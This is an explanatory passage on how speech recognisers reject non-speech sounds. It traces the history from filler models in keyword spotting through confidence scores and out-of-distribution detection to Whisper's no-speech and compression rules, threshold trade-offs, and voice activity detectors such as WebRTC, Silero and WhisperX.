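The network allows any number of keywords, in any order, with filler and silence between them. For "um, collect call please", the best path should go through the filler during "um", the keyword model during "collect", and the filler again for the rest. The telephone system then acts only on the keyword.

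The inventors trained the filler without labelling every sound by hand. They started with entire recordings, including those that contained keywords. The training program used the first rough models to divide these recordings into keywords, silence and other sound. It then built new models from the pieces, divided the recordings again, and repeated the process until the models stopped changing. One filler trained this way worked about as well as the best fillers that needed some hand labelling.

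*Automatic recognition of keywords in unconstrained speech using hidden Markov models* (Wilpon, Rabiner and colleagues, 1990) reports that, with the five telephone commands, the system recognised 99.3% of keywords spoken alone and 95.1% of those surrounded by other speech. Both figures come from recordings that contained a keyword, so they are good evidence that the filler lost few commands, but they do not measure how often a cough or a dial tone set off a command.

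Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory applied the idea to unscripted conversations, using the keywords their system found to sort recorded messages by topic. Hofstetter and Rose (1992), in *Techniques for task independent word spotting in continuous speech messages*, credit the system to a 1990 paper by Rose and Paul.

A filler can be too narrow or too broad. If it is trained only on office noise, a passing siren may fit one of the keywords better. If it combines models of all the speech sounds in the language, in any order, it can match the word "stop" as well as the keyword model does, because s-t-o-p is one possible order. Designers therefore use coarser sound models in the filler, or subtract a penalty from its score, so that real keywords keep an advantage.

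### Testing a word against the filler

A recogniser can also choose the best word first and then decide whether to accept it. *Method and apparatus of rejecting false hypotheses in automatic speech recognizer systems* (Bahler and Higgins, 1990) describes a system that matches the same stretch of sound against keyword patterns and filler patterns in parallel, then compares the ratio of the two likelihoods with a threshold.

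For a stretch of T frames, the usual form of this likelihood-ratio test accepts the word W if

(1/T) [log p(X | W) − log p(X | filler)] > threshold

Dividing by T lets the same threshold work for words of different lengths. A lead of 0.05 per frame adds up to 1 over 20 frames but 5 over 100 frames, so without the division a long word could pass with a much weaker match per frame than a short one.

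Here is an invented example with four clips of 50 frames each. The recogniser's best word is "stop" every time.

| Clip | Score under "stop" | Score under filler | Difference per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bark | −62 | −55 | −0.14 |
| Mumbled "stop" | −56 | −54 | −0.04 |
| Door slam | −58 | −59 | +0.02 |
| Clear "stop" | −48 | −53 | +0.10 |

With a threshold of zero, the test correctly rejects the bark and accepts the clear "stop", but it wrongly accepts the slam and rejects the mumbled "stop". Raising the threshold to +0.05 makes it reject the slam, but it still rejects the mumbled "stop". Lowering the threshold to −0.05 makes it accept both. No threshold gets all four clips right, because the slam scores higher than the mumbled "stop".

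The choice of threshold depends on the consequences of each kind of error. If "stop" halts a machine, a few false alarms may be acceptable. On a telephone line, where the caller can repeat a command, a stricter threshold makes more sense.

Better models can improve both error rates together. *Improvements to a Keyword Recognition Algorithm* (1992) modelled how long each part of a word lasts, which makes a chance match with the wrong timing less likely to be accepted. It reported markedly fewer false alarms per hour at similar recognition rates.

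Knill and Young (1994), in *Speaker Dependent Keyword Spotting for Accessing Stored Speech*, combined the two approaches to search video-mail messages. The first pass used a network containing both keywords and fillers to produce a list of possible keywords. The second pass used only the fillers to compute a comparison score for each possible keyword.

Ajorloo explains in *Speech Recognition Results Confidence Measures* that the Neyman–Pearson lemma makes the likelihood-ratio test optimal under certain conditions. For any permitted rate of false alarms, no other test rejects fewer real words. But this holds only if both probability models are correct, and no filler can give the correct probability for every sound that is not the keyword. The guarantee is therefore weakest for noises unlike those in the filler's training data.

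### Confidence from competing transcripts

Recognisers with vocabularies of thousands of words needed a confidence score for each word in a transcript. Such a recogniser can store the most promising alternatives from its search in a lattice, a network in which each path is a possible transcript with a time for every word. One path might contain "ship" where another has "chip".

The posterior probability of a word is the share of the total probability that belongs to paths with that word at that time:

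P(w | X) = Σ p(X | H) P(H) over paths H that contain w / Σ p(X | H) P(H) over all paths H

If paths with "ship" have a combined weight of 6 and paths with "chip" have a combined weight of 4, "ship" has a posterior probability of 60%, which is low enough that the word should be checked.

The denominator estimates P(X), the term that recognisers normally leave out. In principle, the sum should cover everything that could have produced the sound. A lattice contains only the transcripts that the search kept, so if all of them consist of words, the calculation leaves out the possibility that nobody spoke.

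Return to the bark, and suppose the lattice holds three equally likely words. The second column of percentages includes a filler with the same prior probability:

| Candidate | Score | Posterior with words only | Posterior with filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop | −62 | 93.6% | 0.09% |
| up | −65 | 4.7% | less than 0.01% |
| go | −66 | 1.7% | less than 0.01% |
| filler | −55 | – | 99.9% |

When the lattice contains only words, "stop" looks almost certain even though it fits the bark badly, as "yes" did in the earlier two-word example. If the three words had fitted equally badly, each would have had a posterior of 33%, and a threshold of 50% would have rejected the bark. Word posteriors can therefore detect noise only when no single word fits it much better than the others.

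Adding a filler fixes this example, but the result again depends on how well the filler covers the sound. In slides on confidence measures, Chen, Zhuang and Yu call both the lattice and the filler imperfect sources of competing hypotheses. A lattice is better for finding confusions between words, while a filler is better for finding sounds that match none of the words.

### What survives in current systems

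Small command recognisers still use the filler idea. Researchers commonly use Google's Speech Commands, a public collection of one-second recordings, as a test with twelve classes. Ten are words such as "stop" and "go", one is "silence" and one is "unknown". The "unknown" examples are other spoken words, such as "cat" and "house", while the "silence" examples include background noise such as a running tap.

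A neural network with these classes calculates a score z for each one and converts the scores into probabilities:

P(class k | X) = exp(zₖ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The two extra classes let the network classify a sound as something other than a command. But the network learns "unknown" from particular training examples, so it won't necessarily put every unfamiliar sound in that class. A bark is neither a spoken word nor a running tap, so the network may label it "unknown", "silence" or "stop". Training on more varied noise reduces this risk, for the same reason that it improves a filler model.

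Noise labels in transcripts are also still used. Speech collections mark laughter or coughing with tokens such as "[laughter]". A recogniser can learn to output these tokens, and its software can then delete them. *Modeling disfluency and background events in ASR* (1999) investigated whether careful hand labels of this kind could help train both the sound models and the language model of a large-vocabulary system. Whisper's no-speech token is similar but coarser, since it labels a segment of up to 30 seconds rather than a single cough.

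The separate filler model largely disappeared from general transcription when neural networks took over the whole task. In a hidden Markov recogniser, each word and each noise had its own acoustic model, so Ward could add a model of a sneeze and score it against the word models. An end-to-end network estimates P(W | X) directly, so it has no separate p(X | W) to compare with a filler model's score. To make it handle a new kind of noise, developers generally have to train the network itself on examples labelled with a noise token or an empty transcript.

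Fillers also came to seem unnecessary for speech. Keyword systems had needed them mainly because callers used words outside a tiny vocabulary, but end-to-end recognisers write letters or pieces of words, so they can spell almost anything a speaker says. They still needed an alternative to words for sounds such as coughs and slams.

The blank symbol in CTC and transducer systems partly replaces the filler, because it gives the recogniser an alternative to the letters at every frame. The recogniser also assigns the blank to many frames of ordinary speech, so a high blank probability in one frame does not mean that the frame contains noise. Encoder-decoder recognisers have no such alternative at each frame.

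## Can the recogniser's own scores show that it is hearing something else?

Current recognisers have no filler model to compare with the words, but they compute a probability for every token they output. Developers can turn these probabilities, or other numbers from inside the network, into a score for each clip. They choose a threshold and discard the transcript of any clip whose score falls on the wrong side of it. The simplest version of this method needs almost no extra computing and leaves the recogniser unchanged.

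A developer can set the threshold using only real speech, for example by scoring 1,000 spoken clips and choosing the value that 950 of them pass, which gives a false rejection rate of about 5% on similar speech. To measure how much invented text that threshold removes, the developer has to test it on non-speech audio.

### Maximum softmax probability

The simplest score is the probability that the network assigns to its most likely answer. Most networks calculate these probabilities with the softmax function, described earlier for a small command recogniser, so researchers call this score the maximum softmax probability.

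Hendrycks and Gimpel warn against taking a network's highest softmax probability at face value. Softmax raises e to the power of each raw score, so a class whose raw score is 3 higher than another's becomes about 20 times as probable. When they gave random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the most likely digit still had an average probability of 91%. Real digits usually scored higher, though, and this probability separated them from the noise with an AUROC of 0.90.

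For speech, they trained a CTC network on TIMIT, a collection of read English sentences, to output phones, the individual sounds of speech. They then mixed eight kinds of background noise into the test recordings. The voices remained clearly audible, but the network's errors more than doubled. Chinese speech served as a ninth test. They also tried a second network, which classified one frame at a time without CTC. The table gives the AUROC for telling each kind of recording from clean English speech:

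| Recordings to detect | CTC network | Frame classifier | Frame classifier with an extra detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airport noise | 0.99 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Babble of voices | 1.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Car noise | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.98 |
| Exhibition noise | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Restaurant noise | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| Street noise | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Subway noise | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Train noise | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
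| Chinese speech | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 |

The CTC results depend on leaving out the blank symbol. A CTC network gives the blank a high probability in most frames, whether the speech is clear or not, so the maximum softmax probability is high almost everywhere. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore removed the blank's raw score before they calculated the softmax. Here is an invented example with three phones:

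| Frame | Raw scores for "s", "f" and "sh" | Raw score for blank | Maximum with blank | Maximum without blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 6, 1, 1 | 9 | 95% | 99% |
| Noisy | 3, 2.5, 2 | 9 | 99.5% | 51% |

The noisy frame has the higher maximum when the blank is included. If the blank is left out, the score measures how much better the frame matches one phone than the others.

Maximum softmax probability is the probability the network gives its top answer. It does not measure how unusual the sound is, so it can miss distortion. The frame classifier's error rate rose only from 29.69% to 30.43% on distorted speech, and because it still classified most frames as before, its probabilities gave little sign of the change. The extra detector in the last column, a small network, uses more information because it compares the input with a reconstruction made from the classifier's internal vectors.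 Hendrycks and Gimpel trained it on speech with artificial hiss and rumble, yet it also detected the realistic noises.

All of these recordings contain speech, and a recogniser should transcribe an English sentence spoken on a noisy street. With an AUROC of 1.00 for street noise, a threshold set between clean and noisy speech would reject nearly all such sentences. A threshold could reject a bark and keep the sentence only if the bark scored lower than the noisy speech, which the experiment did not test.

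### Disagreement between several networks

The maximum probability can be low because the sound is ambiguous, as when a speaker says something between "ship" and "chip", or because it is unlike anything in the training data. Malinin and Gales (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction*, tried to distinguish the two cases with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks should all divide the probability in about the same way on an ambiguous word, but each may rank a different answer highest on unfamiliar input.

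The calculation uses entropy, which measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread:

H(P) = −Σ p ln p

If P̄ is the average of the probabilities from M networks, then

total uncertainty = H(P̄)

disagreement = H(P̄) − (1/M) Σ H(Pₘ)

Statisticians call this measure of disagreement mutual information. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. Here is an invented example with two networks and two possible words:

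| Situation | Network 1 | Network 2 | Total uncertainty | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both find the word ambiguous | 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0 |
| Each favours a different word | 98% / 2% | 2% / 98% | 0.69 | 0.60 |
| Both favour the same word | 98% / 2% | 98% / 2% | 0.10 | 0 |

For a whole transcript, Malinin and Gales averaged the result over the tokens, so that long transcripts would not automatically look more uncertain. They also introduced a variant, reverse mutual information, that measures how far the individual networks lie from the average:

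(1/M) Σₘ Σ P̄ ln(P̄ / Pₘ)

They trained six recognisers on LibriSpeech audiobooks and tested how well each score distinguished the easier LibriSpeech test set from other recordings. They ran a similar test on ten English-to-German translation networks. These are some of the AUROC values:

| Unfamiliar input | Total uncertainty | Mutual information | Reverse mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder LibriSpeech test set | 0.763 | 0.766 | 0.761 |
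| English meetings | 0.979 | 0.949 | 0.974 |
| French speech | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| French text given to the translators | 0.217 | 0.652 | 0.796 |

Detection became easier the less the speech resembled clean audiobooks. Measuring disagreement barely helped with the recognisers, probably because they give one transcript a very high probability for familiar speech and spread it over many transcripts for anything else.

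The translation models, by contrast, copied the French sentences into the output with high probability. Their total uncertainty was therefore lower for French than for the English they had trained on, which is why the AUROC was far below 0.5. Reverse mutual information still detected much of the French input.

Whisper's "thank you", like the copied French, can be a wrong output with a high probability. An ensemble might expose it, but only if the networks invent different text. If they all trained on the same mismatched subtitles, they might all write "thank you". Malinin and Gales did not test non-speech audio, so the size of this problem is unknown. An ensemble of six also needs about six times as much computing as one recogniser, although it made fewer errors, with a word error rate of 4.2% rather than 5.6% on the easier test set.

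### Distance from the training examples

Another kind of score ignores the network's answer and compares its internal vector for a clip with the vectors for the training clips. Bukhsh and Saeed (2022), in *On Out-of-Distribution Detection for Audio with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, tested this on small sound classifiers. They took the vector from the layer before the output, scaled it to length 1, and measured its distance to the k-th nearest training vector:

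dₖ = ‖z − zₖ‖, where z is the vector for the new clip and zₖ its k-th nearest neighbour

The system rejects the clip if this distance exceeds a threshold. If k is 5 and the threshold is 0.6, the system accepts a new recording of "stop" whose fifth-nearest neighbour is 0.3 away and rejects a bark whose fifth-nearest neighbour is 0.8 away. Because the system uses the fifth neighbour instead of the first, one odd training clip that resembles a bark is not enough to get the bark accepted.

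One of their classifiers recognised 31 English keywords. The researchers set the threshold so that 95% of the keyword clips passed, and then counted how many unfamiliar clips passed too:

| Unfamiliar clips | Passed with maximum softmax probability | AUROC | Passed with nearest neighbours | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental sounds (ESC-50) | 34.0% | 0.959 | 9.75% | 0.986 |
| Coughs, sneezes and other vocal sounds | 36.2% | 0.955 | 4.65% | 0.988 |
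| Spanish keywords | 67.3% | 0.878 | 39.4% | 0.931 |
| English commands from another collection | 73.0% | 0.761 | 52.3% | 0.841 |

This test did include non-speech audio. Filtering by the nearest-neighbour score cut the share of environmental sounds that the classifier accepted as keywords from 34% to under 10%, but it also rejected 5% of the real keywords. It was much less effective for Spanish keywords and for commands from another collection, although some of those commands may have been among the 31 keywords.

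ODIN, a more complex method based on softmax probabilities, did better than nearest neighbours here, letting through only 5.5% of the environmental sounds. The result also depended on the classifier's task. When Bukhsh and Saeed trained the same kind of network to distinguish coughs, sneezes and similar sounds, the nearest-neighbour score let through 49% of the environmental sounds.

A keyword classifier chooses one label from a short list, whereas Whisper writes free text. Outsiders cannot calculate the distance score for Whisper because OpenAI has not released its training data. Even if they could, a small distance would not show that a sound contains words. The training data included segments without speech, so a bark might lie close to another bark in the training set.

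### Detecting invented text in business calls

*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) tested scores on text that Whisper had actually invented. It used the annotated earnings calls described earlier, which include 3,611 transcripts from Whisper large-v3. Invented text appears in 858 of them (23.8%). The clips contain speech, so the task was to find the invented text among words that were actually spoken.

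The researchers trained a simple classifier on the three scores that Whisper's software already calculates, namely the no-speech probability, the mean log-probability of the tokens, and a measure of repetition. They report its F1 score, which combines precision, the share of flagged clips that really contain invented text, with recall, the share of clips with invented text that the classifier flags:

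F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The classifier reached an F1 of only 23.6%, which is worse than flagging every clip. On the whole collection, flagging every clip has a precision of 23.8% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 38%. The researchers' other results imply that invented text was rarer in the test clips, at about 15% to 18%, but flagging every test clip would still give an F1 of 26% to 30%.

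This shows that combining Whisper's existing scores in a simple way is not enough. Jasiński and colleagues conclude that the scores cannot distinguish invented text from words that are hard to recognise because the sound is poor. The three scores may still contain some information, because F1 depends on the threshold, and a classifier that flags too few clips can have a low F1 even if its scores rank the clips fairly well.

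They also tested scores that need only the transcript and the recording:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Characters written per second | 0.682 |
| How improbable the text is according to the language model GPT-2 | 0.660 |
| How well the words line up with the sound, according to wav2vec | 0.608 |
| Share of repeated five-word sequences | 0.503 |

The amount of text per second of audio was the most useful score, because invented text often contains more words than anyone could say in the length of the clip. The repetition score was no better than guessing, but only 18 clips contained a loop for it to detect. A classifier that combined scores of this kind had an F1 of 37.7%.

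A detector that used the decoder's internal activations did much better, with an F1 of 65.5% and an AUROC of 0.876. The activations therefore contain information missing from Whisper's three summary scores.

Another approach is to train a recogniser to account for its own uncertainty. *Whisper-Aware LLM* describes a model that learns to estimate how uncertain the signal is. On the paper's noise recordings, the model produced text for 4.5% of the files, compared with 25.2% to 35.5% for four other recognisers. *Whisper-Aware LLM* attributes most of the reduction to a component that guides the decoder with a general instruction for the recording. Because this approach changes the recogniser, the result does not show that a threshold on an existing recogniser's scores could achieve the same reduction.

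### How Whisper decides to discard a segment

Whisper's software has a rejection rule of its own. It discards the text for a segment only if two conditions hold:

- The no-speech probability is above 0.6.
- The mean log-probability of the tokens is below −1.0.

Radford and colleagues added the second condition because the no-speech probability alone was "not sufficient" to identify segments without speech. If the decoder gives its text a high probability, the software keeps the text even when the no-speech probability is high. This saves some real speech, but it also saves inventions. Four invented segments illustrate the rule:

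| Sound | Text | No-speech probability | Mean log-probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mumbled remark | "see you tomorrow" | 0.70 | −0.60 | Kept, correctly |
| Fan | "thank you" | 0.85 | −0.40 | Kept, wrongly |
| Engine | "so" | 0.30 | −1.30 | Kept, wrongly |
| Random hiss | "Fjell" | 0.85 | −1.60 | Discarded, correctly |

The fan's "thank you" passes because its mean log-probability is high, as in the earlier toy example. The engine's "so" passes because its no-speech probability is low.

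The second condition is especially weak against stock phrases, because every predictable token raises the mean. Suppose each token after the first has a probability of 0.95, and the end token counts too. For the text to be kept, the probability p of its first token must satisfy

(ln p + (n − 1) ln 0.95) / n ≥ −1

where n is the number of tokens. A single word plus the end token passes if the first token has a probability of at least 14%. With three tokens in total, 5.5% is enough, and with six, 0.3% is enough. A stock phrase can therefore pass even if the decoder gave its first word very little probability.

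Looking only at the first token would not solve this, because the first word of real speech can be uncertain too. OpenAI's *Create transcription*, the documentation for its transcription service, includes a sample result from the newer model gpt-4o-transcribe. The text is "Hey, my knee is hurting and I want to see the doctor tomorrow ideally." The token "Hey" has a probability of 35% (a log-probability of −1.04), the same as "thank" in the toy example. Most of the other tokens are above 99%.

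The documentation's examples give a no-speech probability only for the older model, whisper-1. For some newer models, users can instead request the log-probability of each token. A user who relies on these values alone can still miss invented words that the model scored as highly probable.

Aparin and colleagues applied Whisper's two conditions to several collections of non-speech audio. These are the shares of clips that the rule failed to discard:

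| Collection | Whisper small | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| MUSAN noise | 79.2% | 63.1% |
| WHAM!, background noise | 66.9% | 92.0% |
| FSD50K without speech, music or human sounds | 80.8% | 73.6% |
| UrbanSound8K | 67.0% | 95.2% |

The rule failed on most clips in every collection, and neither model was consistently better. According to Aparin and colleagues, invented text often has both a high mean log-probability and a low no-speech probability, so it meets neither condition for removal.

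For large-v3 on city noise, the low no-speech probability seems to be the bigger problem, because the filter described earlier, which uses only that probability, still left text for 76% of the UrbanSound8K clips.

The rule still improves transcripts of long recordings. In Radford and colleagues' tests on seven collections, adding it lowered the average word error rate from 10.6% to 10.2%. The largest improvement was on clips from a late-night television show, where the rate fell from 5.71% to 4.61%. These recordings are mostly speech, so the rule can improve their transcripts even though it often fails on noise.

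### Loops and repeated attempts

To catch loops, Whisper's software tests how well the text compresses. Compression programs save space by storing repeated passages only once, so a loop shrinks much more than ordinary text. Deepgram's *Exploring OpenAI Whisper Speech Recognition* gives the formula:

compression ratio = length of the text / length of the compressed text

A compression ratio above 2.4 counts as a failure. For example, an ordinary sentence of 120 characters that compresses to 100 has a ratio of 1.2, while a 250-character loop of repeated text that compresses to 20 has a ratio of 12.5.

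This test misses short loops. The transcript "dog, dog, dog, dog" has 18 characters, so it would fail only if it compressed to fewer than 7.5 bytes. The compression format, zlib, adds a header and checksum totalling six bytes to every text, which leaves too little room for even one "dog". The test also cannot catch "thank you" or "so".

A failed test leads to another attempt, not to an empty transcript. The steps, with the default settings that Mintlify lists in its documentation of the software, are:

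1. The decoder writes the text at temperature 0, where it favours the most probable tokens.
2. The software tests whether the compression ratio is above 2.4 or the mean log-probability is below −1.0.
3. If either is the case, the decoder tries again at temperatures of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0, which make its choices increasingly random.
4. The software accepts the first text that passes both tests, or the last attempt if none does.

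Randomness can break a loop because the decoder no longer has to choose the most probable next token, which in a loop is usually the repeated one. But Whisper's creators, quoted in the GDELT Project's *Experiments with Whisper ASR Model Parameters*, say that the result after many attempts is both less likely to be a loop and "less likely to be correct".

Retrying could even replace an unusual invented word with a common invented phrase. Suppose the first attempt on a noisy clip is "Fjell", with a mean log-probability of −1.6 and a no-speech probability of 0.45. The software tries again and gets "thank you" at −0.4, which it accepts. A reader who might have noticed the odd word now sees a phrase that looks genuine.

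The evidence on how much the retries help is mixed. When the GDELT Project switched them off for a television broadcast, repeated text replaced more than half of the transcript. Radford and colleagues call the temperature changes crucial for long recordings, but their results list identical word error rates with and without them on all seven collections. Either the retries made no measurable difference at that stage, or one row of the table is a copy of the other.

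SemanticDiff's *Avoid computing higher temperatures on no_speech segments* records a change to Whisper's code that skips the retries when the first attempt already indicated silence and the segment is about to be discarded. Developers made the change because the no-speech probability does not depend on random choices, so another attempt cannot change it.

This change introduced an error, and SemanticDiff's *Bugfix* records the later correction. Suppose a fan produced a long loop with a no-speech probability of 0.7 and a mean log-probability of −0.1. The loop failed the compression test, so the software should have tried again, but it skipped the retries because it took the high no-speech probability to mean silence. The discard rule then kept the loop as speech because its mean log-probability was high. Since the correction, the software skips the retries only if the mean log-probability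 is also too low.

### Moving the no-speech threshold

Changing the 0.6 threshold is the easiest way to make Whisper reject more. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala tested four thresholds on the unmodified medium version. As in their main tests, their filter used only the no-speech probability, so it is stricter than Whisper's default rule at the same threshold.

The hallucination rates are averages over ESC-50, UrbanSound8K and FSD50K, and the false rejection and word error rates are averages over the two LibriSpeech test sets. The last two columns apply the rates to the call centre from the first section, where 500 of 10,000 daily clips contain no speech:

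| Threshold | Hallucination rate | False rejection rate | Word error rate | Invented transcripts per day | Lost utterances per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 13.08% | 0.80% | 5.77% | 65 | 76 |
| 0.5 | 20.42% | 0.35% | 5.54% | 102 | 33 |
| 0.6 | 29.49% | 0.14% | 5.48% | 147 | 13 |
| 0.7 | 42.75% | 0.09% | 5.46% | 214 | 9 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.4 removes more than half of the remaining invented transcripts, but it loses real utterances at an increasing rate. Going from 0.6 to 0.5, the call centre avoids 45 invented transcripts and loses 20 real utterances. Going from 0.5 to 0.4, it avoids 37 and loses 43. If a lost utterance is as bad as an invented one, 0.5 is the best of these four settings for this mix of clips. A lower threshold would be better for recordings with more silence.

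The figures are not exact. The paper's separate results for the three noise collections at a threshold of 0.6 average 27.7%, not 29.49%, and the paper does not explain the difference.

When the same researchers lowered large-v3's threshold from 0.9 to 0.5, its average hallucination rate fell from 72.36% to 45.99%. They conclude that changing the threshold is not enough for this model. But even at 0.5, the filter rejected only 0.08% of the speech clips in the easier LibriSpeech test set and none in the harder one, so a lower threshold is worth testing.

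Another experiment in the paper suggests how well a threshold on the no-speech probability could work. The researchers altered large-v3's activations while it ran, a method that a later section examines, but only for clips with a no-speech probability of at least 0.05. Clips below 0.05 kept their original text. Afterwards, 2.74% of the UrbanSound8K clips and 8.38% of the ESC-50 test clips still had text. These include every clip that had invented text and a no-speech probability below 0.05. Simply discarding the unmodified model's text for clips at or above 0.05 would therefore have given hallucination rates no higher than these.

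The plain threshold would have rejected at least the 2.86% of speech clips in the easier LibriSpeech test set that the altered model rejected, and possibly many more, but the exact share is unknown. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala do not compare the plain threshold with the altered model, although doing so would show how much of their method's benefit comes from altering the activations and how much from acting on low no-speech probabilities.

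Every false rejection rate in these tests was measured on LibriSpeech's audiobook readings, which have few long pauses. Whisper calculates one no-speech probability for a window of up to 30 seconds, so a single quiet "yes" in a long silence may not lower that probability much. The speakers with aphasia in the study by Koenecke and colleagues were silent for 41% of the recorded time. For people who speak softly or hesitate, the false rejection rate at a threshold of 0.4 could be well above 0.80%, but it can't be estimated from the sweep.

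## How well do filters before and after the recogniser work?

Developers can also add programs around the recogniser without changing it. A voice activity detector (VAD) ahead of the recogniser passes on only the stretches with speech. A text filter after it removes loops and known invented phrases from the transcript.

Barański and colleagues made the most direct comparison of filters before and after the recogniser. On short spoken clips surrounded by noise, Whisper large-v3 had a word error rate of 104.8% with no filter, 17.1% with a text filter after it, 8.0% with a good detector before it, and 6.5% with both. Both filters look much weaker in other published results, mostly because the studies used different detectors, phrase lists and ways of counting.

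### From loudness to neural networks

The simplest detector measures loudness. For a frame of N samples it computes the root mean square,

RMS = √((1/N) Σ x²)

and labels the frame as speech if the result is above a threshold. A slammed door passes this test more easily than a quiet voice. *Window Size Versus Accuracy Experiments in Voice Activity Detectors* (2026) found that such a detector did worse than random guessing at most settings. In *Window Size Matters* (2026), which used 7.1 hours of noisy speech, loudness had an AUROC of about 0.76, against 0.917 for a small neural network, TEN VAD. The F1 score of the loudness detector was no better than that of a rule that labels everything as speech. Since 74.5% of the material was speech, that rule already has an F1 of about 85%.

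Telephone engineers improved on simple loudness detectors by comparing each sound with the background noise. iTecSpec's *Technical Description*, an extract from a mobile telephone standard, describes a detector that splits the sound into frequency bands and divides the level in each band by a running estimate of the noise there. The hum of a fan soon becomes part of the estimate and stops counting as speech, but a bark is too sudden to be absorbed this way, so the detector can still mistake it for speech.

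The detector in WebRTC (2012), Google's open software for calls in web browsers, adds statistical models of speech and noise. It processes each frame of 10 to 30 milliseconds as follows:

1. If the total energy is below a minimum, the frame is not speech.
2. Otherwise, the detector measures the energy in six frequency bands.
3. For each band, it calculates how probable that energy would be in speech and in noise, using two bell curves for each.
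4. It takes the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities.
5. It labels the frame as speech if the logarithm for any one band is high enough, or if the weighted sum over all six is.

This is the likelihood-ratio test that older recognisers used with filler models, except that it compares speech in general with noise. Users can choose from four modes. For 10-millisecond frames, the weighted sum must reach 57 in the most lenient mode and 1,100 in the strictest. The weights add up to 66, so if all six bands agree, the most lenient mode requires each band's energy to be twice as probable under speech as under noise, and the strictest requires it to be about 130,000 times as probable.

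Six energy values give little information about what made a sound. A bark, for example, can have much the same values as a shout. *One Voice Detector to Rule Them All*, a 2022 article in The Gradient by two developers of a competing detector, says that WebRTC often fails to tell speech from noise.

Their own detector, Silero, is a neural network they trained on about 13,000 hours of speech in 100 languages. According to IB-Robot's model card, version 6 takes 512 samples (32 milliseconds) at a time, along with a memory of what came before, and returns the probability that the chunk contains speech. The usual threshold is 50%.

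*FireRedASR2S* (2026) compares five detectors on 9,443 recordings in 102 languages. Wizwand's *Voice Activity Detection on FLEURS-VAD-102 (test)* lists the results, which count individual frames:

| Detector | Non-speech labelled as speech | Speech labelled as non-speech |
|---|---|---|
| FireRedVAD | 2.69% | 3.62% |
| Silero | 9.41% | 3.95% |
| TEN VAD | 15.47% | 2.95% |
| FunASR | 44.03% | 0.42% |
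| WebRTC | 2.83% | 64.15% |

WebRTC raised few false alarms in this test because it labelled little as speech, and it missed almost two thirds of the spoken frames. FunASR has the opposite problem, labelling too much as speech. The team that built the test also made FireRedVAD. The recordings are of people reading sentences aloud, so the non-speech frames are mostly ordinary pauses. The table is therefore better evidence of how much speech each filter loses than of how well it rejects barks and sirens.

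### Protecting the edges of words

A detector that judges every chunk separately would cut words to pieces. The word "stop" starts with a quiet hiss and contains a brief silence before the "p". Most detectors therefore smooth their decisions with two thresholds, a high one to start a segment and a lower one to end it. Here is an invented example with the thresholds 0.767 and 0.377:

| Chunk | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
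|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of speech | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Single threshold of 0.5 | – | speech | speech | – | speech | – | – |
| Two thresholds | – | speech | speech | speech | speech | speech | – |

The single threshold splits the word in two and loses its end. The pair of thresholds keeps the word in one piece but still misses the quiet "s" in chunk 1. To catch quiet beginnings like this, the browser detector that ricky0123 documents adds a short stretch of earlier sound to the front of every segment. It also discards segments in which too little of the sound scored above the higher threshold, because these are more likely to be clicks than words.

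WebRTC protects word endings by continuing to report speech after the last speech frame, for up to 150 milliseconds in its most lenient mode and up to 100 in its strictest. All these measures also let some noise through.

### How WhisperX cuts a recording

Bain, Huh and colleagues (2023), in *WhisperX*, built a widely used system around this idea. WhisperX runs a detector over the whole recording before Whisper hears any of it, by default a neural one called pyannote with the two thresholds used in the example above. It then prepares the detected segments for Whisper's 30-second window:

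- If a segment is longer than 30 seconds, WhisperX cuts it at the moment between 15 and 30 seconds where the probability of speech is lowest, which is usually a breath or a short pause.
- It merges neighbouring segments as long as they span no more than 30 seconds together, because Whisper makes fewer errors when it has more context.

Whisper transcribes each resulting piece without using the text of the previous one, and its own timestamps no longer determine where a piece begins. Invented text in one piece therefore cannot cause errors in the next. A merged piece can still contain a short pause.

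On two collections of long recordings, WhisperX reduced errors modestly. The insertion rate counts added words per spoken word, and the last column counts repeated five-word sequences:

| Recordings | System | WER | Insertion rate | Repeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TED talks | Whisper | 10.5% | 7.7% | 221 |
| TED talks | WhisperX | 9.7% | 6.7% | 189 |
| YouTube videos | Whisper | 12.5% | 3.2% | 131 |
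| YouTube videos | WhisperX | 11.8% | 2.2% | 75 |

According to their description of the settings, Bain and colleagues also ran plain Whisper without the earlier text as context, so the improvement comes from cutting the audio, not from removing the context. The gains are small partly because a TED talk has few long stretches without speech. An older recogniser without a text-writing decoder, wav2vec 2.0, produced only 29 repeats on the YouTube videos, though its WER was 28.0%.

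### Removing loops and listed phrases

A text filter works on the finished transcript. The one that Barański and colleagues built has three steps, the last of them optional.

The filter first collapses loops by keeping one copy of any passage that repeats immediately, so "thanks for watching thanks for watching" becomes "thanks for watching". This can also shorten real speech, such as "no, no, no" or a telephone number with several fives in a row.

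Next, the filter searches the text for the phrases on its list. It uses the Aho–Corasick algorithm, which finds all of them in a single pass, because checking hundreds of phrases one after another would be slow. The algorithm stores the phrases as a tree in which each branch spells out one phrase letter by letter. For every point in the tree, it also stores where to continue if the next letter does not match.

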